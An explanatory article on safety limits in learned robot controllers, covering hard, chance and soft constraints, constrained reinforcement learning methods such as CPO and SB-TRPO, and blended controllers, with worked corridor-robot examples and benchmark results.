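# Hard Safety Limits and Tolerable Violations in Learned Control of Factory, Warehouse and Hospital Robots

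## Learned robot controllers and three kinds of safety limit

A robot controller is the software that turns sensor readings into commands for a robot's motors. For decades engineers wrote this software by hand, and most industrial robots repeated a fixed motion behind a fence. Robots that move shelves through a warehouse, pass parts to a worker or hold an instrument against a patient's body meet situations that nobody can list in advance, so engineers increasingly fit the controller to recorded data or let it improve by trial and error. These robots have to work within limits, such as a minimum distance from people, a maximum force on tissue, a delivery deadline or a cap on electricity costs. Small or rare violations are acceptable for some of these limits but not for others, and keeping a robot within a limit at all times takes rather different engineering from keeping it there nearly all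 the time.

### The control loop and the learned policy

A controller works in a loop. At each tick of a clock it reads the robot's state, written x (position, speed, joint angles, perhaps the estimated positions of people nearby), computes a command u, such as an acceleration or a target joint angle, and sends it to the motors. The time between two ticks is the sampling time. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review that covers both control theory and machine learning, write the next state as

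xₖ₊₁ = fₖ(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)

where k counts the ticks, f stands for the physics of the robot, and w collects what the controller does not choose, such as an uneven floor or a shove from a passer-by. The command usually stays constant between ticks, so for one sampling time the robot acts on old information.

Real robots nest several such loops. According to Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, the learned part of most learned robot arms issues 5 to 50 target positions a second, and a hand-tuned servo beneath it converts each target into torque, running at up to 1,000 cycles a second. Whether the arm is pressing on a workpiece or a person's wrist, the servo's torque grows with the gap between the target and the actual position until something yields or a limit trips.

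Control engineers call a rule that maps states to commands a feedback controller, and machine-learning researchers call it a policy. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) treats the terms as synonyms. A learned policy is one that an algorithm has fitted, usually a neural network. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries commands, often in simulation first, and receives a numerical reward for each outcome. The algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards. The early commands are close to random, and later ones still include experiments because a policy that never tries anything new stops improving. These experiments may be unsafe. In imitation learning, an expert (a person steering the robot, or a slower controller that plans by optimisation) supplies pairs of states and commands, and the algorithm fits the network to reproduce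 them.

Neither procedure contains a safety limit unless an engineer adds one. If collisions reduce the reward, a policy that works fast and occasionally collides may still earn more reward than a slow, careful one. Schoellig and colleagues, in their comparison of methods, list the guarantees for model-free reinforcement learning, which uses no model of the robot's physics, as "none intrinsic". They list somewhat better guarantees for imitation, but only with an added margin for the network's error or a step that corrects its output.

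Engineers can often check a hand-written controller by reading its code. If the robot should brake whenever its scanner detects something within a metre, a reviewer can find the line that makes it brake and follow every path that leads there. A neural network's code contains only arithmetic, and the braking behaviour, if the network has it, is spread across thousands or millions of fitted numbers, none of which concerns braking in particular. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, report that such policies are hard to interpret, often fail in situations unlike their training data, and can go wrong on deliberately altered inputs. Model checking, the classical way to prove a program correct, explores every possible execution of a discrete model of the program. A network that reads continuous joint angles or camera images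 has no short list of executions to explore, although researchers have developed other kinds of proof for such networks.

### Hard, chance and soft constraints

To state a limit precisely, one writes a function c that is zero or negative while the robot respects the limit and positive when the robot breaks it. For a minimum distance of half a metre, c is 0.5 minus the current distance in metres. Brunke and colleagues then distinguish three levels of safety, of which the strongest is the hard constraint:

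cₖ(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ) ≤ 0 for every tick k from 0 to N

This must hold for every possible disturbance w, which is only possible if w is bounded. Engineers often model noise with a bell curve, which has no largest value, so under that model some gust or slip, however improbable, would be too large for any controller to handle. A hard guarantee that a robot will never violate a limit therefore applies only while the floor, the motors and the people stay within stated bounds.

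A chance constraint, the middle level, asks for less:

Pr(cₖ(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ) ≤ 0) ≥ p for every tick k

Here p is the required probability of respecting the limit. The formula becomes the hard constraint only at p = 1, leaving aside events of probability zero. Even values very close to 1 still permit violations. A robot that takes ten commands a second goes through 288,000 ticks in an eight-hour shift. With p = 0.9999, the constraint permits, on average, up to 28.8 ticks of violation per shift. With p = 0.999999, it permits up to 0.288, or roughly one every three and a half shifts, but a warehouse running a hundred such robots would still be permitted an average of 28.8 per shift. These averages add up whether or not the violations are independent, so the permitted number grows with the length of the shift and the size of the fleet unless p = 1, which makes it zero.

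The weakest level is the soft constraint, which comes in two forms. One replaces the zero on the right-hand side with a slack ε, the permitted overshoot, and adds a penalty that grows with ε. Engineers like the slack because an optimiser facing a hard constraint it cannot satisfy may return no command at all. Schoellig and colleagues point out that for convex problems, where every local optimum is also a global one, a heavy enough penalty proportional to the overshoot gives the same solution as the hard constraint whenever the hard constraint has one. The controller then breaks the limit only where no sequence of commands could have kept it. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so this equivalence does not carry over to learned policies.

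The other form limits the expected total over a whole run:

E[c₀ + c₁ + … + cₙ₋₁] ≤ d, where n is the number of ticks in the run

It makes most sense when c is never negative, say 1 in each tick that breaks the limit and 0 otherwise. If c could go negative, long stretches of good behaviour would offset a collision. The number d is the violation budget, and much of the training of safe policies aims to stay within one. A budget of 0.1 allows one violating tick in every ten runs, but it also allows ninety-nine clean runs followed by one with ten violating ticks in a row. A chance constraint implies a budget of n(1 − p), but a budget does not imply an equally strict chance constraint, since all of a policy's violations may occur at the one doorway where people tend to step out.

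Most robots have safety limits at more than one level. Brunke and colleagues observe that limits on the command are typically hard, because a motor cannot exceed its maximum torque, whatever command the software sends, while limits on the state may be soft.

### Which limits may be broken, and who decides

| Setting | A breach people can usually tolerate | A breach they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | An arm uses more energy per part than planned, or wears out its gears early | The arm crushes a hand against a fixture |
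| Warehouse | A mobile robot brings a shelf two minutes late | The robot strikes a worker |
| Hospital | A delivery robot passes closer to a patient than the patient finds comfortable | A surgical robot tears tissue |

The right-hand column has a long history. Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, recounts the death of Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford plant in Michigan, in January 1979. When the automated inventory system had a fault, he climbed into a storage rack to fetch parts by hand, and the arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle that was still running crushed him from behind. The machine was carrying out its program, with no learning involved. Nonfatal injuries are more common. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* cites figures from OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, in which severe finger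 injuries, including amputations, are common in accidents with stationary robots.

The relative danger of the settings is harder to judge. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports that 355 of the 369 accidents in which a robot injured its operator in Korea between 2009 and 2019 happened in manufacturing. But manufacturers used 89% of the industrial robots, so the figure mostly reflects where the robots were. *Trends in Robotics Research in Occupational Safety and Health* notes that warehouses, where people and mobile robots cross the same floor, have been studied much less.

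People, not the learning algorithm, sort the limits into the two columns. The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, divides the responsibility between a first part for robot manufacturers and a second part on the design of the complete system in which a robot works. This division makes sense because the maker of an arm cannot know whether a customer will install it next to a steel post that could trap a hand. Whoever assesses the installed system has to grade the possible injuries. *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* provides a scale that runs from contact that only startles the operator, at level 1, through abrasions and bruises to crushing and fractures. Such a scale ranks the injuries, but the employer, the regulator or the clinician must still judge where on it they stop being tolerable.

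Even a safety rule can be soft. In *What to Do When You Can't Do It All*, Rahmani and O'Kane (2020) imagine a robot that juggles and makes balloon animals in a retirement home. Its mission, to keep visiting both common rooms, is hard. The wishes of the manager and the residents, some of whom would rather not see the balloons, are soft and ranked by importance. With three wishes, the planner assigns penalties of 9, 3 and 1 for breaking them, so it never breaks the most important one to satisfy the other two. Rahmani and O'Kane also allow safety rules on this list, and the planner will break even the top-ranked one whenever the mission requires it.

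The acceptable contact force depends on the task. *Tool-tissue forces in surgery* (Golahmadi, Khan and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 45 studies and found that average forces were lowest in eye surgery, at 0.04 newtons (N), about the weight of four grams. A trial of training for robotic suturing, *Robotic hepaticojejunostomy training in novices using robotic simulation and dry-lab suturing (ROSIM)*, used 4 N as the threshold for potential tissue damage. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes a research group that set a cap of 10 N for robotic ultrasound, where a probe presses on the body from outside, but cautions against treating such figures as universal. Engineers cannot simply use the lowest figure everywhere, because too little force leaves the operation unfinished. In *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025)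 define force limits that vary with the surface and the phase of the task, and count comfort and trust as part of safety when a robot works with people. The acceptable delay also depends on the task, since delivering clean linen ten minutes late does little harm, but delivering blood that late to a patient in surgery could be dangerous.

### Why avoiding a collision now is not enough

A robot with a hard limit against hitting anyone needs more than a check at every tick that it is not touching a person. A moving robot cannot stop at once, so that check would detect the problem too late. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 miles per hour. No driver could prevent the crash, even though the car has not yet hit the wall.

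What the robot needs is a controlled invariant set, a set of safe states in which some permitted command can always keep the robot. In the discrete form that Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, uses, a set S that contains no collision states qualifies if

for every x in S there is a permitted u such that F(x, u) is again in S

where F gives the next state when disturbances play no part. A robot that starts in S can stay there for ever, one tick at a time. The word "permitted" carries much of the meaning, because S shrinks when the brakes are weaker. For many robots the easiest such set to find consists of states at rest: a stationary robot stays put as long as it keeps receiving the stop command. Hence the usefulness of a braking manoeuvre that ends in one of those states, which *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic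 Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) uses as its fallback.

A mobile robot carrying supplies along a corridor makes the idea concrete, and the same robot will serve as the example in later sections. It travels at 1.5 m/s, roughly a brisk walk, and can brake at 3 m/s². A person stands still in its path. The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, 1.5² / (2 × 3) = 0.375 m. If 0.1 s passes between the moment the person becomes visible and the moment the brakes bite, the robot covers another 0.15 m at full speed, so it needs 0.525 m in all. For any speed v, delay τ and deceleration a, the robot is in its safe set when the free distance ahead is at least

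vτ + v²/(2a)

At 0.45 m from the person, the robot still satisfies the limit because it has touched nobody. But it travels 0.15 m during the delay, and the remaining 0.30 m is too short to stop in, so it hits the person at about 0.67 m/s even under full braking. If it had slowed to half the speed beforehand, it would have needed only 0.17 m to stop.

Real delays can exceed the 0.1 s assumed here. The robot arm in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) runs a learned policy ten times a second and takes about 0.04 s from camera to command. If someone steps out just after one reading, the next may come up to 0.1 s later, adding to that delay. Larger models are slower. Zhang and Deng give 0.05 to 0.3 s for one pass through a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motion. These models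 often issue commands for 0.5 to 2 s of motion at a time, and new observations do not affect the policy's commands during whatever part of that motion the robot executes. At 1.5 m/s, 2 s of motion covers 3 m of corridor.

The safe distance is also only as accurate as the figures used to calculate it. If a heavy load or a wet floor cuts the braking to 2 m/s², the robot needs 0.71 m instead of 0.525 m, and a guarantee calculated for the dry floor no longer applies. If the person walks towards the robot, the set also depends on the assumed walking speed. Even if every figure is correct, being in the set means only that some command would keep the robot safe. At exactly 0.525 m that command is full braking, and the network may output something else.

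## Training a policy to keep violations rare

A network learns to brake in time only if its training treats late braking as worse than early braking. Researchers usually record a cost for each violation, separate from the reward for doing the job. The training algorithm then searches for the policy that earns the most reward while keeping the expected total cost within a set limit. This problem is called a constrained Markov decision process, and most research on safe reinforcement learning starts from it.

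### Reward, cost and budget

A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, the commands available in each, the probabilities of the next state and a reward r for each tick. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and command, not on how the robot got there. The constrained version adds a cost c and a budget d. For a single cost, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, look for the policy π that will

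maximise R(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

subject to C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

The expectation E averages over starting states, chance events and the policy's random choices. For the hospital robot in the corridor, r might be 1 for a delivery, minus a small amount for each second of travel, and c might be 1 for each tick the robot spends within half a metre of a person.

The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, keeps the sums finite but makes later violations count for less. With γ = 0.99 and ten commands a second, a violation ten seconds into the trip counts 0.37 times as much as one at the start. Experimenters therefore tend to report the undiscounted total for each episode (one run from start to finish).

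### The Lagrangian method

The oldest approach turns the budget into a price. The algorithm maximises

R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

where the multiplier λ, never negative, is the amount of reward that one unit of cost cancels. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and estimate its reward and cost.
2. Change the network slightly, in the direction that raises reward minus λ times cost.
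3. Replace λ by λ + α(C(π) − d), or by zero if that is negative, where α sets the speed of adjustment.

Suppose the budget is 0.1, λ is 1 and α is 2. If the policy's cost is 0.6, λ rises to 2, and violations count twice as much in the next policy update. If the cost then drops to 0.05, λ falls to 1.9.

Fixing the penalty for violations in advance would be simpler, but the right value is hard to guess. Achiam and colleagues tried this on a simulated four-legged robot that was rewarded for running in a wide circle, with leaving a narrower zone counted as a violation. With a penalty of 1, the robot committed a huge number of violations, and with a penalty of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

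The adjustable penalty weight, λ, lags behind the policy. In the same task, the robot kept roughly to its budget until about the 350th round of training, when it learned to run and its cost rose sharply before λ could catch up. When Achiam and colleagues started λ at 1,000 in simpler tasks, the robot stayed within the limit but lost much of the reward. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, describe a related problem. Once the policy is within its budget, λ falls and reward dominates the updates again, so the policy may drift back out and oscillate around the limit. Their remedy samples commands near the one the network proposes and trains the network towards one with a lower predicted cost. It applies only during training and does not adjust the finished robot's commands. With the standard method, only the final policy can be expected to respect the budget, and only if training converges.

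### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam and colleagues wanted every intermediate policy to stay within the budget too. Their algorithm, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), recalculates the penalty weight at each update and restricts the new policy to a trust region. This is the set of policies whose command probabilities differ from the current ones by an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most δ. Within this region, CPO looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is at most the budget d.

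CPO makes these estimates from episodes the old policy has already run. For each command, it estimates how much more cost the command leads to than the old policy's average from the same state. These differences predict the new policy's total cost fairly well as long as it visits mostly the same states as the old one, which is why CPO limits the size of the move. If no policy in the trust region meets the budget, CPO takes a recovery step, ignoring the reward and moving in the direction that lowers the cost fastest. In either case, it shortens the step until the estimates satisfy the constraints.

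Achiam and colleagues proved a bound on the expected cost after an exact update:

C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest expected extra cost, in any state, of following the new policy instead of the old one for one tick. With the common settings δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted excess comes to 1,400ε. Even an ε of 0.001 would allow 1.4 units of cost above the budget. This is a worst case, and in the simpler experiments CPO held the cost almost exactly at the limit. But real updates are not exact. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) lists further errors from the finite number of sample episodes, from treating curved functions as straight lines or parabolas, and from inverting a matrix with as many rows as the network has parameters.

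### What a bound on expected cost permits

Even if training keeps C(π) at or below d, violations can cluster in a few runs, and the average can hide rare but severe failures. If a bump that startles a worker counts as 1 and a crushed hand counts as 1,000, setting d to 1 per shift allows an average of one crushed hand every thousand shifts, provided nothing else goes wrong.

If every episode with a violation has an undiscounted cost of at least 1, the share of such episodes cannot exceed d. A budget of 0.1 therefore means that at least nine in ten episodes are free of violations, but it doesn't predict whether the next one will be. A budget of 1 or more does not limit this share at all. Researchers test policies on Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, and its extended successor, Safety Gymnasium, which are both collections of simulated robot tasks with a reward and a cost. *Stochastic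 Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Safety Gymnasium as built around budgets of expected total cost, with a standard limit of 25. A policy can meet that limit and still violate the safety rule in every episode.

The average also runs over starting states. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts a single global condition on this average with constraints that must hold from each state separately. If a hospital robot starts 99 of every 100 trips from a storeroom, with an expected cost of 0, and the other from outside the emergency department, with an expected cost of 5, its average cost is 0.05.

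*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves zero constraint violation for the policy it returns. However, it defines a safe policy as one whose expected cost stays below a threshold, so individual runs may still exceed that threshold.

### Why the best policy may choose at random

An ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and commands has an optimal policy that always picks the same command in a given state, but a process with a budget for violations may not.

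Suppose the corridor has a blind corner. Taking it fast saves 8 seconds but has an expected cost of 0.02 per trip. Taking it slowly has an expected cost of zero, and the budget is 0.005 per trip. Always going fast would use four times the budget, and always going slowly would use none of it. The best policy goes fast on a randomly chosen quarter of the trips, which brings the expected cost to exactly 0.005 and saves an average of 2 seconds per trip.

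The general reason is that reward and cost are both linear in how often a policy uses each command in each state. *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) notes that the problem can be written as a linear program. Its unknowns are these frequencies, and its conditions are one balance equation per state and one limit for the budget. Some optimal solution lies at a corner of the feasible region, where there are at most as many positive frequencies as conditions. The budget condition therefore allows one extra positive frequency, so this solution uses a second command in at most one state.

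Randomising in this way is sensible for energy use or gear wear. At the blind corner, it means the robot takes a risk with a person on one trip in four even though it has a safe option, and the budget allows this. A hard limit rules out such randomising, because any chance of choosing the risky command makes the expected cost positive.

### Why a budget of zero is not enough

In theory, setting d to zero prevents violations, because costs are never negative and their expected total can be zero only if violations have probability zero. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) uses this formulation and explains why the usual algorithms handle it poorly.

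When the limit on violations is zero, measured violations can never fall below it, so the Lagrangian multiplier can rise but never fall. The policy may remain unsafe for a long time if the multiplier starts low. If it starts high or climbs too far, the policy becomes overly conservative, and the multiplier cannot come back down to correct this.

CPO can get stuck with a poor policy while recovering from too many violations. Wagner and colleagues show this with a small example. One command leads from a starting state to a second state, which earns the reward but where one of two commands may cause a violation. The best policy goes to the second state and always picks the harmless command there. But a policy that still sometimes picks the dangerous command can also reduce its expected violations by going to the second state less often. CPO does this, and can never afterwards raise the probability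 of going there, because that would increase expected violations. Similarly, a hospital robot trained with CPO might avoid bumping into patients by staying in the storeroom.

Every method that learns from violations has fewer of them to learn from as the policy improves. A batch of episodes with no violations looks the same whether the true rate is zero or one in ten thousand. In many Safety Gymnasium tasks, the cost is 1 when the robot touches a hazard and 0 when it misses by a centimetre, so the policy learns nothing from a near miss.

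### SB-TRPO: taking part of the available safety gain

Wagner and colleagues' algorithm, Safety-Biased Trust Region Policy Optimisation, first appeared in December 2025, and they have since revised the paper. At each update it asks for the highest reward within the trust region, subject to

C(π_new) ≤ C(π_old) − β(C(π_old) − c*)

where c* is the lowest cost that any policy in the region achieves, and β, the safety bias, lies between 0 and 1. If the current cost is 20 and one update could bring it down to 16, then β = 0.75 demands a cost of at most 17 and leaves the rest of the permitted change for improving the reward. With β = 1 the rule becomes CPO, recovery step included.

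In practice, the algorithm computes the change to the network's parameters that raises reward most and the change that lowers cost most. It then adds them, giving the cost change the smallest weight that still delivers the required cut. Training still produces a single network, not a blended controller. For finite problems and exact updates with β below 1, Wagner and colleagues prove that the cost converges to the lowest achievable value and the reward to the best value possible at that cost. For the practical version, they prove only that sufficiently small steps, computed from exact gradients, lower the cost, and do not lower the reward when the two aims do not conflict.

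The SB-TRPO paper compares its method with ten existing ones, including CPO and several Lagrangian methods, on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks. In five, all at the hardest level (level 2), a simple wheeled or sliding robot drives in a circle, pushes a box or reaches a goal. The other two impose a speed limit on a hopping robot and a swimming robot. Each method trained for 20 million time steps from five random starting points ("seeds"), and the ten existing methods had a violation budget of zero. The table shows the share of episodes without a violation, and the average reward when episodes with a violation count as zero.

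| Task | SB-TRPO: clean episodes | SB-TRPO: reward | CPO: clean episodes | CPO: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 0.99 | 7.5 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Point Push | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.77 | −1.2 |
| Car Push | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.93 | −1.3 |
| Point Goal | 0.68 | 1.6 | 0.86 | −1.3 |
| Car Goal | 0.66 | 1.4 | 0.82 | −0.73 |
| Hopper Velocity | 1.0 | 860 | 1.0 | 880 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 0.98 | 48 | 0.99 | −3.8 |

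SB-TRPO clearly does more useful work than CPO on most tasks. In videos of Car Goal, CPO's robot avoids the area with the hazards, while SB-TRPO's robot steers slowly around them. But a third of SB-TRPO's episodes on the two Goal tasks contain a violation. None of the eleven methods completed more than 89% of episodes without a violation on either task, and the safest, a variant of CPO, had negative reward.

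The Car Goal results also show that a policy can meet a limit on average cost even when some episodes far exceed it. SB-TRPO's mean cost there was 18 per episode, below the benchmark's standard limit of 25. But about 66% of episodes had zero cost, so the others must have averaged roughly 53.

Wagner and colleagues then gave four of the rival methods a budget of 15 on four tasks. On Swimmer Velocity, CPO's share of clean episodes fell from 0.99 to 0.001, so nearly every episode included a violation. On Car Circle it fell from 0.99 to 0.54. They conclude that the larger budget adds little reward on easier tasks like these. That seems too strong for CPO on Car Circle, where the reward from clean episodes alone rose from 0.96 to 8.3. On Point Goal, three of the four methods gained some reward and lost some safety, and the fourth changed little.

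They attribute the remaining violations partly to rare cost signals and to noise from the finite number of episodes, which affect all the methods. They assume that training happens in simulation, where collisions hurt nobody, and recommend additional safeguards when the finished policy is in operation.

### Newer methods

*COP-Q* (Li, Zanger and colleagues, June 2026) addresses errors in critics, the extra networks that many algorithms train to predict future reward and safety. A policy tends to exploit whatever the critics overrate. The usual defence is to train several critics and lower the prediction where they disagree, but doing this separately for reward and safety can make the policy too cautious. COP-Q lowers the safety prediction according to its own uncertainty, then uses the correlation between reward and safety errors to avoid lowering the reward prediction more than necessary.

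Li and colleagues tested COP-Q on "hard-safety" tasks, in which a fall ends the episode. This is a weaker requirement than a limit that must always hold, because the algorithm maximises a sum of reward and safety signals. Over 1,000 test episodes, averaged over ten seeds, the hopping robot fell 7 times, the two-legged walker 13, the four-legged robot 23 and the humanoid 31. The humanoid fell more than 900 times with the alternative methods, but 31 falls is still about one in every 32 episodes. The safety signal in these tests included forward speed. When Li and colleagues replaced it with a signal that recorded only whether the robot was still upright, COP-Q lost its safety advantage and its training became unstable on two of the robots.

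*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) replaces the total cost with a measure of how soon the policy will violate a limit. In its simplest form, this risk is γᴺ, where N is the number of ticks until the first violation. With γ = 0.99, a collision ten ticks away gives 0.90, one a hundred ticks away gives 0.37, and a policy that never collides gives zero. The network can therefore learn that a state is dangerous before anything has gone wrong in it. When the policy change that raises reward conflicts with the one that lowers risk, the algorithm removes from each the part that opposes the other.

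In one of Hao and colleagues' tests, which resembles the corridor robot, a vehicle must brake before a fixed obstacle. The learned measure of risk matched the true stopping boundary except in states that training had rarely visited. The policy stopped in time from all 15 test positions, while three of the four rival methods hit the obstacle from at least one. On four Safety Gymnasium goal tasks, with five seeds, the violation rate was between 0.30% and 4.91%, compared with 4.79% to 50.17% for CPO. These figures are not directly comparable with SB-TRPO's, although they look far better. CPO violated the limit in 14% of Wagner and colleagues' Point Goal episodes but had a violation rate of 50% in Hao and colleagues' version, so the set-ups must differ considerably.

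A few experiments record no violations of hard constraints. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) reports that a simulated robot broke none of its hard constraints in 5,000 episodes on simple terrain, though it exceeded a soft limit on the position of its leg joints 6.45% of the time. If the episodes were independent, this result would rule out, with 95% confidence, a hard-constraint violation rate above roughly one in 1,700 episodes. At that rate per trip, a robot making fifty trips a day would break a hard constraint about once every five weeks.

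## How blended controllers work

An engineer often has two controllers for the same robot, a task controller that works fast but breaks a limit too often and a cautious one that seldom breaks it but gets less done. The engineer can combine the two into a blended controller instead of training a third policy from scratch. Many blends need no model of the robot's physics, only the commands the two controllers propose and a record of what followed. Some blends pick one controller's command, for a whole run or a single tick, and others mix the two commands.

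### Choosing one controller for a whole run

The simplest blend draws a controller at random before each run and keeps it to the end:

uₖ = π_task(xₖ) at every tick k with probability q, and uₖ = π_cautious(xₖ) at every tick with probability 1 − q

The robot that took the blind corner fast on a quarter of its trips followed this scheme, with q = 0.25. Because each run belongs entirely to one controller, the expected cost of the blend is

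q C(π_task) + (1 − q) C(π_cautious)

An engineer who knows both costs can therefore solve for the q that just meets a violation budget.

Usually nobody knows the costs in advance, and they change with the load or the starting point. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, treat the choice of controller as a contextual bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly sees some information, picks one of several options and observes only that option's result. Before each run, their method predicts every controller's performance loss and safety cost under the current conditions and scores it by loss + μ × cost. It then picks a controller at random, giving higher probabilities to those with lower scores. The weight μ is zero if that keeps the estimated cost of the random pick within the budget. Otherwise, the method raises μ just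 enough to bring the estimate down to the budget, up to a cap on μ.

In the usual Lagrangian methods, the weight on the constraint depends on past violations, so runs below the limit can offset later runs above it. Pandit and colleagues count only the excesses. They tested the method on a simulated drone with six hand-designed controllers and a limit of 1.75 cm on the average overshoot above a target height, and on a simulated building with eight thermostat schedules. The total excess over the limit was 6 to 9 times lower than with two existing methods. On the drone, the method settled within 1,000 flights, compared with about 10,000 for the others. It still exceeded the limit while learning how each controller compares with it, and the guarantee only bounds this excess. The guarantee also assumes that some mix of the controllers stays below the limit by a known margin.

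### Choosing at every tick

A hospital robot may cross an empty corridor and a crowded lobby on the same trip, so one choice per trip is crude. A switching blend chooses again at each tick:

uₖ = π_task(xₖ) if sₖ = 1, and uₖ = π_cautious(xₖ) if sₖ = 0

where some rule sets sₖ. Gohari, Djeumou and colleagues (2020), in *Blending Controllers via Multi-Objective Bandits*, learn this rule while the robot runs. Their bandit keeps two scores for each controller, the reward and the safety at the next tick, with safety being the cost with its sign reversed, so that higher is better for both. It repeats five steps:

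1. Describe the context. For each controller, a fixed function turns the current state into a list of numbers, ψ. In the experiments, these numbers came from the neural networks that estimate the value of the controllers' commands.
2. Estimate the scores. The algorithm fits coefficients θ to all past ticks by least squares, separately for reward and safety, and predicts each score as θ·ψ.
3. Add a confidence margin, β√(ψᵀV⁻¹ψ), where V summarises the contexts seen so far and β sets the confidence level. The margin is wide for unfamiliar contexts and shrinks as data accumulate.
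4. Compute each controller's maximal loss, which is the largest amount by which another controller beats it on either score.
5. Use the controller with the smallest maximal loss, drawing at random if there is a tie, and record the actual reward and cost.

Bandit algorithms typically add the margin so that rarely tried options can still be chosen. Here it also applies to safety, so a controller with a short record looks safer than its data suggest.

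One controller Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. Gohari and colleagues prove that their rule never picks a controller whose estimated scores, margins included, are dominated. When neither controller dominates, the rule picks the one with the smaller maximal loss. In their example, controller A has expected scores of 0 and 1, and controller B has 2 and 0. Choosing A loses 2 on the first score and choosing B loses 1 on the second, so the rule picks B. If the first score is reward and the second is safety, B is the less safe controller. The comparison makes sense only if a unit of reward matters as much as a unit of safety, which the method assumes. The rule does not include the violation budget.

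The main theorem bounds Pareto regret, which at each tick is the amount by which the chosen controller's expected scores would have to rise for no other controller to dominate it. With high probability, the total after T ticks is at most a constant times √T log T, so the average per tick tends to zero. The bound on this average shrinks slowly, falling about sevenfold between ten thousand and a million ticks. The proof assumes that the true expected scores are linear in ψ with fixed but unknown coefficients, that these coefficients and the contexts are bounded, and that the noise has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's.

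A robot can have low Pareto regret and still be unsafe. If the task controller earned more reward than the cautious controller at every tick, a robot that always used it would have zero Pareto regret, however high its cost, because the cautious controller would never dominate it. A second theorem bounds the average maximal loss by the average of the algorithm's estimates plus a term that shrinks like 1/√T. An operator can compute those estimates while the robot runs, but they need not approach zero.

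Gohari and colleagues tested the bandit on three Safety Gym tasks.

| Task | Task controller | Cautious controller |
|---|---|---|
| Point-Goal: reach a zone while avoiding dangerous areas | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
| Point-Push: push a box to a zone while also avoiding pillars | TRPO | CPO |
| Car-Button: press the right button while avoiding moving boxes | TRPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |

PPO and TRPO are standard reinforcement-learning algorithms that ignore the cost. Each reported figure is an average over 30 episodes of 1,000 ticks. On all three tasks, the blend's average reward and cost were between those of the two controllers it combines, so it was safer than the task controller but less safe than the cautious one.

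The "safe" controllers in the blend had learned only to keep their average cost below a fixed threshold, so they too may violate the safety rule. Gohari and colleagues warn that a blend's safety depends on the safe controllers that go into it.

They also measured how often the bandit chose correctly, that is, avoided a dominated controller. To determine the correct choice at each tick, they froze the environment and tried both controllers from the same state. The rate was always above 0.5, which they describe as significantly better than random switching. This is weak evidence if ticks where neither controller dominates count as correct, because random switching would then also score above 0.5.

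The method's main advantage is that it doesn't require knowledge of the robot's dynamics, unlike the older practice of switching to a verified backup controller. It can also combine any number of controllers. If a hospital adds a safety rule, engineers can train one controller for that rule and add it to the blend, whereas a policy trained with CPO would need retraining. Gohari and colleagues also suggest that companies could share a safe controller's commands without revealing how the controller works.

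Bandits of this kind have since run on real robots. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025), a bandit chose among two risk-averse walking policies and an ordinary one as a four-legged robot walked. It learned from reward alone, with no separate safety score. On flat ground and on a ramp, it settled within about two minutes on the highest-reward policy. On grass, it ruled out the most risk-averse policy but kept alternating between the other two, whose rewards were similar to each other but fluctuated a lot.

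### Averaging two commands

Instead of choosing, a blend can send the motors a weighted average:

u = (1 − α) u_task + α u_cautious, with α between 0 and 1

Suppose the corridor robot's task controller proposes speeding up at 0.5 m/s² and the cautious controller proposes braking at 3 m/s². With α = 0.5, the robot brakes at 1.25 m/s².

This formula became established in shared control, where one of the two commands comes from a person. Dragan and Srinivasa's *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013) describes a robot that predicts what its operator is trying to do and blends its own command with the operator's. Their earlier conference paper, *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (2012), traces such assistance back to manipulators for radioactive material, proposed in 1963, which could turn a crank from imprecise hand movements. It also shows that many later methods amount to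 the same average with different rules for α.

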